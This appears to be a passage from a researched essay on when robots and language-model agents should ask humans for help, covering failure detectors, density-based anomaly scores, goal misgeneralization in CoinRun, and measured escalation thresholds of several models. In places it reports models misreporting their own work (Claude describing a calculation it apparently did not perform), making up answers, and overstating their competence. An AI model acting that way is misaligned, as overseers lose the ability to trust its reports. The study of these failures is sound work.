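None of these signals has an obvious cut-off, so designers usually set one using held-out data, which is data not used in training. Suppose the hospital records the highest unfamiliarity score in each of 19 successful deliveries and sets the threshold at the largest of these scores. If the next successful delivery comes from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 20. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its thresholds this way. A limit of 1 in 100 would require at least 99 successful deliveries.

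This guarantee limits needless calls but does not limit false familiarity. A useless signal that gave every situation the same score would satisfy it, because no score would ever exceed the threshold and the robot would never call. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that they would need examples of failure to guarantee anything about missed failures. Collecting such examples can endanger the robot and its surroundings.

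Römer and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm when an RND error and a measure of uncertainty about the next actions are both high. Across five tasks, the best threshold covered by their guarantee caught 72% of failures. It also flagged 16% of successful runs, which exceeds the guaranteed limits of 1% to 10%, probably because many test runs involved altered objects or positions. A more sensitive threshold without the guarantee caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, the same kind of threshold caught nearly every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

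Assuming that new situations come from the same distribution as the held-out ones is a problem for a gate meant to catch new situations. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, set thresholds on ordinary runs of real robots, then gave the robots a crumpled towel to fold or an unfamiliar green towel for wiping up a spill. Most of their detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds based on successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but a hospital can collect those runs only after it knows what has changed.

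Data with known right answers can support a guarantee about errors. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. Given a new instruction, the model scores several possible actions, and the robot keeps those above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help. KnowNo's designers set the threshold using example instructions whose correct actions they know. If new instructions resemble these examples, the actions the robot keeps include the correct one with a probability the user has chosen. The examples therefore limit how often the robot acts wrongly, but only on average across instructions, so all the permitted errors could fall on the dangerous ones.

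Other thresholds reflect what is convenient to measure. Hoque and colleagues base theirs on the share of the time a person is available. If that is 1%, they set the threshold so that the robot would have asked for help in the most novel 1% of the states it has already visited. This protects the person's time but doesn't measure how dangerous the other 99% are. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses 100,000 deliberately invalid examples for each skill, such as attempts to pick up a table, and compares an ensemble's variance on these with its variance on training data. This gives evidence about unfamiliar inputs, but only the kinds the designer thought of.

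### How well the gates choose when to ask

Keller and colleagues tested whether their distance scores could identify the situations in which a robot most needed help. The robot attempted ten simulated household tasks. Its policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and a stronger policy stood in for the human helper. The table shows the benefit of handing over the least familiar situations, on a scale where 0 is no better than choosing at random and 1 is as good as choosing with perfect hindsight.

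| Signal | Choosing across all tasks | Choosing within a task | Computing time for 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score from the inputs | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.8 minutes |
| Distance score from the action network | 0.51 | 0.11 | 8.9 minutes |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 38.8 minutes |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | 0 | – |

The distance scores did as well as the ensemble with a fraction of the computation. But counting the demonstrations of each task worked just as well across tasks, so the distance scores and the ensemble had mainly identified which tasks the robot had been taught. That is useful in a new setting where nobody can supply such a count. Within a task, none of these measures helped much, partly because the same starting situation often led to success on one attempt and failure on the next.

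The scores did better within tasks, at 0.40 to 0.46, when Keller and colleagues altered the images and instructions. However, the helper had trained on the same kinds of alteration, so asking it for help was more useful than it would usually be. Some alterations that the score detected almost perfectly lowered the robot's success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made it fail completely. Moving objects was harder to detect and lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

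*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which Plaut co-wrote, made a broader comparison with similarly discouraging results. It tested 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 simulated environments. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19, a detector based on distance in a learned embedding did clearly worse than simple measures of the agent's confidence in its next action. The score was the reward minus a fixed penalty for each step under expert control, so these results concern average performance more than rare disasters.

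Language-model agents also use confidence in this way. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and a gate computes the small model's uncertainty from the probabilities that model gave to the words of the proposal. If the uncertainty is too high, a larger model chooses the action from scratch. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) argues that this threshold is a rule of thumb, and that raw uncertainty scores need calibration on data before they can support a guarantee.

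Some recent systems try to predict more directly whether help is worthwhile. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a learned policy that alerts an operator more often where it predicts that intervention will help. In a study with a physical robot, this improved exploration and reduced the operators' workload. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, object that many uncertainty gates need new calibration whenever the robot's policy changes. Their gate instead uses a separate model that estimates from video how far the robot has progressed through its task, and it calls a person when progress falls or stalls. They scored each gate by averaging the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left alone. At its best setting for each of four simulated tasks, their gate scored at least 96%, higher than any of the ensemble or density methods they compared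 it with. This approach works well for a dropped cup, which a person can pick up, but on the stairs the gate would detect a loss of progress only after the robot had fallen.

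## Why estimated familiarity fails under function approximation

A table of visit counts shows 0 for every junction the hospital robot has never entered. A trained model has no such default because it uses function approximation, which replaces separate table entries with a rule that generalizes across situations. This rule gives a familiarity estimate for every picture. Premise 4 holds for trained estimators only if those estimates are low wherever the robot is incompetent, and they might not be, for several reasons.

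### A second person who starts fights

In the bar-fight puzzle, the learner assumed the bar had one instigator and one peacemaker. Suppose it really has two instigators, Ann and Dan, and a fight breaks out whenever either is there without Eve, the peacemaker. The learner still considers only the 90 hypotheses with a single instigator.

As before, the learner asks about Ann, Bob and Cal on the first night and is left with 21 hypotheses. In each, the instigator is one of those three. The next night Dan comes in with Fay. All 21 hypotheses predict a quiet night, so the learner does too, but Dan starts a fight. After one question, the learner is confidently wrong about 32 of the 128 groups that the other seven patrons can form.

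More questions don't solve the problem. Later nights may leave only the hypothesis that Ann is the instigator and Eve the peacemaker. The learner then never says "I don't know" again, although its predictions are wrong for 128 of the 1,024 possible groups. The bar owner would notice the first unexpected fight, and the robot would notice its first error after falling down the stairs, but a KWIK learner sees the outcome only when it has declined to answer.

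*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) drops the realizability assumption, so even the best hypothesis in the learner's class may be somewhat wrong. It shows that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

A variant of the enumeration algorithm shows what error can remain. Suppose the answers are free of noise and some hypothesis is always within η of the truth. The learner then works as follows:

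1. It removes a hypothesis only if the hypothesis misses an observed answer by more than η.
2. If two surviving predictions differ by more than 2η, it says "I don't know". The true answer must be more than η away from at least one of them, so each question removes at least one hypothesis.
3. Otherwise it answers with the midpoint between the highest and lowest surviving predictions. The midpoint is within η of the best hypothesis, which is within η of the truth, so the answer is within 2η.

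If the robot's best hypothesis misjudges the chance that a move works by up to 0.05, the robot's answers can be off by twice that, or 0.1, which is enough to ruin a long plan. η is the best hypothesis's largest error on any input, so if that hypothesis is right about 199 moves but treats the stairwell move as certain to be harmless, η is 1. The answers are then only guaranteed to be within 2 of the true probability, which guarantees nothing because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The designer also has to know η in advance.

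Even when η is small, learning to make good decisions can take a very large number of attempts. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that estimates the value of each action in a world without chance. Like a KWIK learner, it predicts a value where earlier data determine it and explores where they don't. It finds the best policy efficiently if its approximation error is at most about ρ/√d, where ρ is the smallest gap in value between a best action and any worse one, and d measures the complexity of the class. For weighted sums, d is roughly the number of features, so with 100 features and a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 0.01. When the error is well above the bound, the number of attempts any learner needs grows exponentially in some problems.

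### Different places with the same representation

Most estimators work from a representation φ(s) of the picture s, such as an embedding, rather than from the picture itself. If φ(s) = φ(s′), any signal that depends only on the representation must give both pictures the same value. For example, if the network represents the top of the stairs the same way it represents a ramp, the estimator will rate the two as equally familiar. This is true of pseudo-counts, distances and ensembles, and neither a different threshold nor more data for the estimator can change it.

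Networks merge situations like this because their training doesn't require them to keep the differences. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The task hadn't required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two overlapped heavily in the network's representation. When the researchers compared a dog with a picture of a familiar kind, a distance-based score rated the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

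Larger networks keep more of the differences, but the improvement is slow. To estimate the best any detector could do with a given representation, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign pictures, although a real detector would have no foreign examples. On a difficult set of foreign pictures, this classifier still ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly, even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so 5% isn't a true lower limit, but that classifier would also need foreign examples.

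Merging is harmless if the merged situations are alike in everything that matters. *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko, 2014) bounds the error when they are only nearly alike. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the merged model's rewards and transition probabilities differ from the real ones by less than ε, then the best average reward per step in the merged model differs from the real one by at most ε(D + 1). D is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to get between. The paper also gives examples in which the difference is more than εD/56, so the error can grow in proportion to D.

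If the robot can get anywhere in the hospital in 100 steps, an ε of 0.001 keeps the difference to about 0.1 per step. But the robot can never get back from the stairwell, so D is infinite and the bound no longer limits the loss.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by computing the signal from the raw observation instead, and some evidence supports this. Danesh and colleagues, who compared 23 handover methods, also trained gates by reinforcement learning in the test environments, with the expert present, to find out how good a gate could be. In 15 of the 19 environments, gates that received the raw observation did better than gates that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues took this as a sign that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire useful, easily extractable information about its own uncertainty.

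These gates had been trained in the same environments where the researchers tested them, so they could learn which parts of the observation mattered. A gate without that training has to treat every shadow and poster as potentially important, so nearly every observation will look new. The network must discard details to recognize anything as familiar, and it can do so safely only if it has been given information about which details don't matter.

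### Low density and the choice of units

If an agent calls a situation unfamiliar when a model of past data gives it a low probability density, its judgment depends on how the designer encodes the data. Suppose a robot carries cube-shaped boxes with sides from 10 cm to 1 m, every length being equally likely. If the robot records the side length, all boxes have the same density and none is unusual. If it records the volume instead, the values for small boxes are closer together, and the smallest box has 100 times the density of the largest.

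A gate that calls the porter about the least dense 5% of boxes would therefore call about the largest. If the robot records the logarithm of the side length, the same gate calls about the smallest. The reason is the formula for a change of variables. If f is the new encoding, the density at x becomes

p(x) / |f′(x)|,

so it falls wherever the new encoding spreads the data out. For volume, f(x) = x³ and f′(x) = 3x², which is 0.03 for the smallest box and 3 for the largest.

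*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that for practically any choice of target densities, some re-encoding that loses no information gives each situation its chosen density. Requiring the data to follow a standard distribution such as a bell curve doesn't help, because with two or more dimensions a re-encoding can swap the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data, a verdict about what is anomalous should not depend on the encoding, but density-based verdicts depend on it even if the density model is perfect.

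Le Lan and Dinh give the example of an image that is almost entirely black, with a few white pixels that most people would pick out as odd. The white pixels are all nearly the same shade, while the black ones cover a range of colours a thousand times as large. Both therefore have a density of about 0.001, and a density-based detector ignores the white pixels and flags a particular dark grey. The proofs cover continuous data, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that text has a similar problem, because its probabilities depend on choices such as how to split it into tokens.

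In work from 2018 and 2019 that Li and colleagues cite, generative models had already given higher likelihoods to foreign images than to images like their training data. In one well-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, failed to recognize pictures of house numbers as foreign. Many researchers blamed inaccurate density models. Inaccuracy may well be part of the cause, especially if ordinary and foreign images never overlap, but Le Lan and Dinh's result means that a perfect model could fail too.

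Li and colleagues go further and argue that a better density model can be a worse detector. Suppose ordinary sensor readings follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary readings rates a reading as less familiar the further it is from 0 in either direction. Given one reading of each kind, it correctly rates the foreign one as less familiar 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, rates higher readings as less familiar and is right 92% of the time. The wrong model does better because its centre happens to be shifted away from the foreign readings, and a designer can't choose that shift without knowing where those readings lie.

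Comparing two densities gives a result that doesn't depend on the encoding, because a re-encoding multiplies both by the same factor. A detector can divide the density of ordinary data by the density of a background distribution, but the designer then has to guess how anomalies are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bellemare and colleagues' exploration method also avoids dependence on the encoding, although its pseudo-counts can still be high at a junction the robot has never visited.

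### The coin in the middle of the level

Sometimes a new situation looks familiar and the agent is still skilled in it, but it uses that skill to pursue the wrong goal. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), moved the coin after training. The agent still cleared the obstacles, but it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. In another game, Maze, an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

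Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from a loss of skill, which can happen when the contrast of the agent's image changes. That change alters nearly every pixel, which gives a detector many differences to measure, while moving the coin alters very few.

Plaut describes a 2026 study, by Pavel Czempin, himself and others, of whether an agent could avoid this failure by asking for help. The agent had learned to collect the coin in about 95% of training levels. In the test levels the coin was in a random place, and if the agent asked for help, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. The study compared several gates:

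- MaxProb asks when the probability of the agent's most likely action falls below a threshold. MaxLogit does the same with the raw score behind that probability.
- Ensemble asks when several models disagree.
- Two gates use Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and treats inputs far from its centre as unfamiliar. One works from the image and the other from the agent's internal features.
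- Heuristic ignores the situation and asks with a fixed, small probability at every step.

The baseline asked for help at random at the start of each level. The researchers varied the thresholds and probabilities to measure each gate's average reward at different rates of asking for help. A good gate should earn more than the baseline at the same rate, but Ensemble and the Deep SVDD gates did not. MaxProb and Heuristic did best, though Plaut considers even their success moderate. In Maze, the simple heuristic again beat the sophisticated detectors.

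Heuristic works because the longer a level lasts, the more likely it is to have asked for help. If it asks with a probability of 0.2% at each step, it has about a 10% chance of asking during a 50-step level and an 86% chance during a level that runs to CoinRun's limit of 1,000 steps. Most of its requests therefore come when the agent has missed the coin and is stuck at the wall. So Heuristic responds to a lack of success, which has little to do with familiarity.

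Plaut acknowledges that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. He suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. In that version, as on the stairs, time spent would be useless as a warning.

A preliminary version of the experiment, from 2024, suggests why the other gates did badly. In that version, the mentor took over for one step at a time. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but gates based on the agent's internal features tended to ask only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that those features didn't represent the coin at all. An agent that can find the wall doesn't need to represent a coin that is always beside it, so levels that differ only in the coin's position probably have almost the same representation.

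That can't explain why the image-based gate failed, since that gate didn't depend on the agent's features. Plaut hypothesizes that a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than the ones researchers usually use to test detectors. The hospital has many changes like that. A "wet floor" sign covers little of the robot's view, but it matters more than a newly painted wall.

### What a gate needs to detect

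An out-of-distribution detector is meant to recognize inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Li and colleagues argue that popular detectors based on trained classifiers measure something else. Distance-based detectors measure whether an input has unusual features, and confidence-based detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain about which of its known labels to choose. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

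In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, confidence-based detectors set to pass 95% of familiar images also passed, on average, more than 60% of foreign ones. They could hardly tell images of striped textures from familiar images. The detectors also mistook familiar images for foreign ones. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects and so have more than one correct label, which makes a classifier unsure. The detectors rated these as more familiar than foreign images only about 60% of the time.

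Not all of these results count against an autonomy gate, because its purpose is slightly different. The robot may be right to phone the porter when it can't tell whether an object is a trolley or a bed, even if it has seen thousands of both. It may also be right to act alone on a foreign input that it can handle. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the 95% threshold, over 95% of examples from a foreign dataset passed as familiar. But that dataset contains the same kind of question, so the model may have answered many of those questions correctly. The striped textures are more worrying for a gate, because none of the classifier's labels fits them.

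Li and colleagues also tested common ways of improving detectors.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Combining distance and confidence | Helped with some networks and datasets, but not consistently |
| Training the classifier to be unsure about a set of foreign images | Usually improved detection, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10% |
| Adding a label for "something else" | Worked only for foreign images similar to the examples used in training |
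| Measuring uncertainty about the model's own parameters | Detection got worse as the amount of training data grew |
| Using larger networks and more data | Helped slowly and left substantial errors |

In the test of a "something else" label, the classifier was trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. If a hospital trains its gate with spilled water and fallen trays as the examples of "something else", the gate may have the same trouble with a sleeping visitor.

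The result about parameter uncertainty is a problem for ensembles because, as data grows, their models converge on the same parameters and make the same predictions, even on inputs unlike any they were trained on. If agreement were the measure of familiarity, enough data about corridors would make stairs count as familiar. In practice, ensembles of large networks usually keep some disagreement, since training from different starting points gives different networks. But that disagreement depends on how the networks were trained, and there is no reason for it to be largest where the robot is least competent.

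### What better encodings and larger classes can fix

The learner in the bar can avoid its error by considering more hypotheses. Allowing for two instigators adds 360 hypotheses to the original 90. The hypotheses then disagree about Dan's night out with Fay, so the learner asks. However, the maximum number of questions it may have to ask rises from 89 to 449, and a third instigator would cause the same kind of error again. If the learner considered every possible rule, it could never be wrong in this way, but it could then only memorize answers.

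More varied training can prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected them anywhere in the level. So training doesn't have to cover every position. However, the researchers knew to vary the coin's position, and a hospital may not know what to vary when training its robot.

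An agent may also be able to resolve the ambiguity after training. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, describes an agent called ACE that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, and learned to go for the coin without any information about reward there. This improves on an agent that never notices the change, but it requires experience of the new levels. Such experience is harder to get where mistakes are dangerous, such as at the top of a staircase.

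A learner can also estimate how wrong its representation is. Ortner and colleagues gave their algorithm several representations without telling it how accurate each one was. The algorithm starts with a low guess for each representation's error and doubles the guess if rewards are lower than expected. It therefore detects a bad merge only after rewards fall short, which is good enough for a slow corridor but too late for an irreversible error.

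Abstention theory offers some protection even if no hypothesis is exactly right. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) analysed a learner that finds the classifier with the fewest training errors and answers only where all classifiers with nearly as few errors agree with it. With high probability, every answer it gives matches that of the best classifier in the class, which is useful if that classifier is good. In the bar with two instigators, the best available rule might be the one that names Ann and Eve, and the learner would then repeat that rule's mistakes about Dan. The theory also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

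The guarantees that do hold for deep networks come from setting thresholds on held-out data, and they rely on the same assumption. Every method needs some assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can separate a known distribution from a completely unspecified one better than chance.

Any guarantee about unfamiliar situations therefore requires an assumption about how they relate to familiar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that a mentor's advice carries over between similar states and that the agent measures similarity correctly. There is no proof that a deep network's distances are correct, and they are badly wrong when the network merges the representations of different states. KWIK learning, which needs no distances, is not yet practical for such networks.

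Premise 4 is therefore unproven for trained estimators in the situations where a gate matters most, although some of these estimators may work well in practice. Plaut notes that the agent in his theorem doesn't need to know the right encoding, as long as it can tell when a state is unlike earlier ones. He considers it an open question whether standard detectors in effect measure similarity in a suitable space.

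## What language-model agents say about their own competence

If the hospital robot runs on a language model, the hospital could ask the model how likely it is to succeed instead of using distance scores and ensembles. This requires no stored examples or second network, and the answer can take into account anything in the model's instructions, such as a note about a wet floor. The autonomy gate then compares the stated probability with a threshold. Premise 4 holds for reported familiarity if the stated probability is low whenever the agent is about to fail.

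### Knowing a fact and finishing a task

"Which floor is the pharmacy on?" is a question about knowledge. "Can you get this medicine to Ward 6 by noon?" is a question about whether a long series of actions will work out. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, use different names for the two kinds of confidence. P(IK), the "probability that I know", comes from research in 2022 by Saurav Kadavath and others, who found that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. P(IS) is the "probability that I succeed":

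P(IS) = P(the agent succeeds at task t | I),

where I is the information available when someone asks. I may contain only the task description, or also a half-finished attempt or a finished result.

P(IK) can be high for every fact a task requires while P(IS) is low. The robot may know the whole route to Ward 6 and still fail because a lift has broken down. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model cannot learn by introspection how noisy its tools are or how its environment will change. Yet most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty come from research on single questions and answers.

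### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the robot completes 35 of 100 deliveries. If it reports a 35% chance of success before every delivery, it is perfectly calibrated, because the stated probability matches the actual success rate. But no threshold can separate the deliveries that will succeed from those that will fail. If it instead reports 95% before each success and 85% before each failure, it is badly overconfident, but its discrimination is perfect because a threshold of 90% separates the two groups without error.

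A designer can use a record of past deliveries to correct the overconfident robot's estimates, but this doesn't work for the robot that always reports 35%, because its estimate is the same for every delivery. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in methods that choose between several lines of reasoning. Methods that are well calibrated overall often have trouble telling correct from incorrect reasoning about a single question.

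A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

### A signal for familiar names

Researchers have found some of the internal signals that lead a language model to answer or to admit ignorance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model:

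1. By default, a question activates a circuit that makes the model say it has too little information to answer.
2. If the question is about something the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature becomes active. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something recognizable.
3. This feature suppresses the default circuit, and the model answers.

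The model declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

So the model has something like an autonomy gate: it declines to answer unless a familiarity signal overrides the refusal. According to Anthropic, this signal, the "known entity" feature, sometimes activates when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about a less famous researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence.

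*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found similar signals with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into separate patterns. Some patterns indicated whether the model recognized an athlete or a film. Changing them could make a chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. The patterns came from autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not been through chat training, but they still affected the chat model's refusals. This suggests that chat training made use of an existing recognition signal.

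Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, usefully connected unfamiliar names to refusals. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", because a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. But if the recognition signal wrongly marks something as familiar, the model won't refuse. For example, the hospital's model may have read about Ward 6 in hundreds of documents but have no information about the temporary wall in front of it.

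Asking the model to explain its confidence may not help much. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1. Internally, one path had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so they may have missed it. Even so, the robot's statement that it has checked the route is weak evidence that it did.

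### Imitating better-informed people

Language models first learn by imitating text people wrote, and this can make them overconfident even if they imitate perfectly. Suppose exactly one of the hospital's two lifts works each day. The left one works on 70% of days, and the porters hear over the radio every morning which to use. The robot learns from silent videos of the porters, who always go straight to the working lift and never ask anyone.

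A robot that imitates the porters perfectly never asks either. Like them, it goes left on 70% of days and right on 30%, but its choice is unrelated to which lift is working, so it is wrong on 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of days. Always going left would reduce that to 30%, and asking one question each morning would reduce it to zero.

If h is the information that only the porters have, the imitator takes action a with probability

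P(a) = Σ_h P(a | h) P(h).

Imitating text can lead a language model to make up information and then act as if it were real. Someone who has looked up a date writes it without hedging, so a model that imitates the sentence learns to state dates without hedging, whether or not it knows them. A designer could in principle give the model everything the writers knew, but in practice some of it will be missing, and the model will fill each gap with a guess without indicating that it is guessing.

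When the model instead has more knowledge than the people it imitates, it generates unnecessary questions, which waste time but are usually less dangerous.

Training on rewards can correct both errors. If the robot's reward is 1 for choosing the working lift, −1 for choosing the broken one and 0.5 for asking first, the imitator averages 0.16 per day and a robot that always goes left averages 0.4, so asking first is best. The correction depends on the rewards chosen, however, and other rewards can teach a model to overstate its confidence.

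In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to improve a model's self-knowledge without outside supervision. The model invents tasks it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges the feasibility of each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. After 30 rounds, a small Llama model's score on a test of consistency about its own abilities rose from 34% to 43%, and a small Qwen model's from 39% to 48%. Both also improved by 6 or 7 points on a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions.

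The reward measures only consistency, so a robot that called every delivery feasible would earn the full reward. This makes the gain on outside questions encouraging. Kale and Dhami noticed their models drifting towards tasks that were too simple or too complex, because these made agreement easy, and added filters to remove them. Even after training, the scores were far below what a hospital would want from a gate.

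### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

Once an agent has an estimate of its chance of being right, it needs a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive one from two costs. Escalating, which means handing the decision to a person, costs c_ℓ in labour. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong. If the agent is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w. The agent should therefore escalate when c_ℓ < (1 − p)c_w, or

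p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

Suppose a call to the porter takes 2 minutes of staff time and a wrong delivery takes 50 minutes to put right. The confidence threshold for acting alone is then 1 − 2/50 = 96%. If the robot is 90% sure of the right ward, the expected time spent correcting mistakes is 0.1 × 50 = 5 minutes, so it should make the 2-minute call.

The rule assumes that p is correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant error in the estimates raises the expected loss, and that larger errors raise it further. If the robot overestimates its accuracy by 10 points, a threshold of 96% lets it act alone when its true accuracy is only 86%. At 86%, each delivery it makes alone loses an expected 7 minutes, compared with 2 for a call.

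The higher stakes on the stairs make the rule much more sensitive to errors in the robot's estimate. If a fall is as bad as losing 20,000 minutes of staff time, the threshold is 99.99%. A robot that overestimates its safety by one percentage point will go ahead when its true chance is just under 99%, for an expected loss of about 200 minutes. Estimates this close to certainty are also hard to check, because a small risk can go unnoticed for hundreds of trips, as in the corridor along the top of the stairs. If no amount of staff time could make up for a fall, the threshold is 100% and the robot must always ask.

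The formula also assumes that the person is always right. Nadeem Shaikh, an independent researcher, analyses a weaker language model that can hand over to a stronger but fallible one. In Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, the simplest version of the rule is to hand over when the estimated chance of success falls below

q − γ/L + K/L,

where q is the helper's chance of being right, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer and K the cost of finishing the work alone. If the porter is right 95% of the time and the robot has no work left to do, the threshold in the delivery example drops from 96% to 91%. If finishing the delivery would cost another 2 minutes, it rises to 95%, because handing over also saves those minutes.

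Shaikh proves that the extra loss from using an imperfect estimate depends on how badly calibrated the estimate is, and argues that improving calibration helps more than refining the decision rule. Confident errors do the most damage because no reasonable threshold catches them.

### Eight models, eight thresholds

Language models' behaviour implies a threshold, although none is stated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight models, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

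In each trial, the model first saw the case, along with a hint about how accurate a prediction would be. For example, the hint might be that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. By varying the accuracy in the hints, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

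The last column of the table turns each threshold into the cost ratio for which it would be right, using the formula above.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Right if an error costs this many times as much as asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
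| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were certain to be right. Every model escalated less as its accuracy rose, so all of them used the hint to some extent. But neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Replacing GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would lower a hospital's threshold by 38 points, even if the hospital changed none of its own settings.

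The researchers then removed the hints, so each model had to rely on its own sense of its accuracy. They inferred this self-estimate from how often the model escalated. If it escalated as often as it had with hints of 90%, they took its self-estimate to be 90%. Across 304 combinations of model and type of case, 66% of these self-estimates were too high. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

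An average can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments. A robot with errors like these would keep asking for help in corridors it could handle and drive without asking into rooms it couldn't.

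The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also largely independent of their thresholds for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but was still among the models that escalated most readily. Frequent escalation is therefore poor evidence that an agent estimates its abilities realistically.

### Training a model to follow the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to make models escalate at the right threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the right threshold a 75% chance of being correct. In some runs they also let the models reason longer first. The table shows how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and escalating with this help.

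| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62% | 65% |
| Told the costs | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

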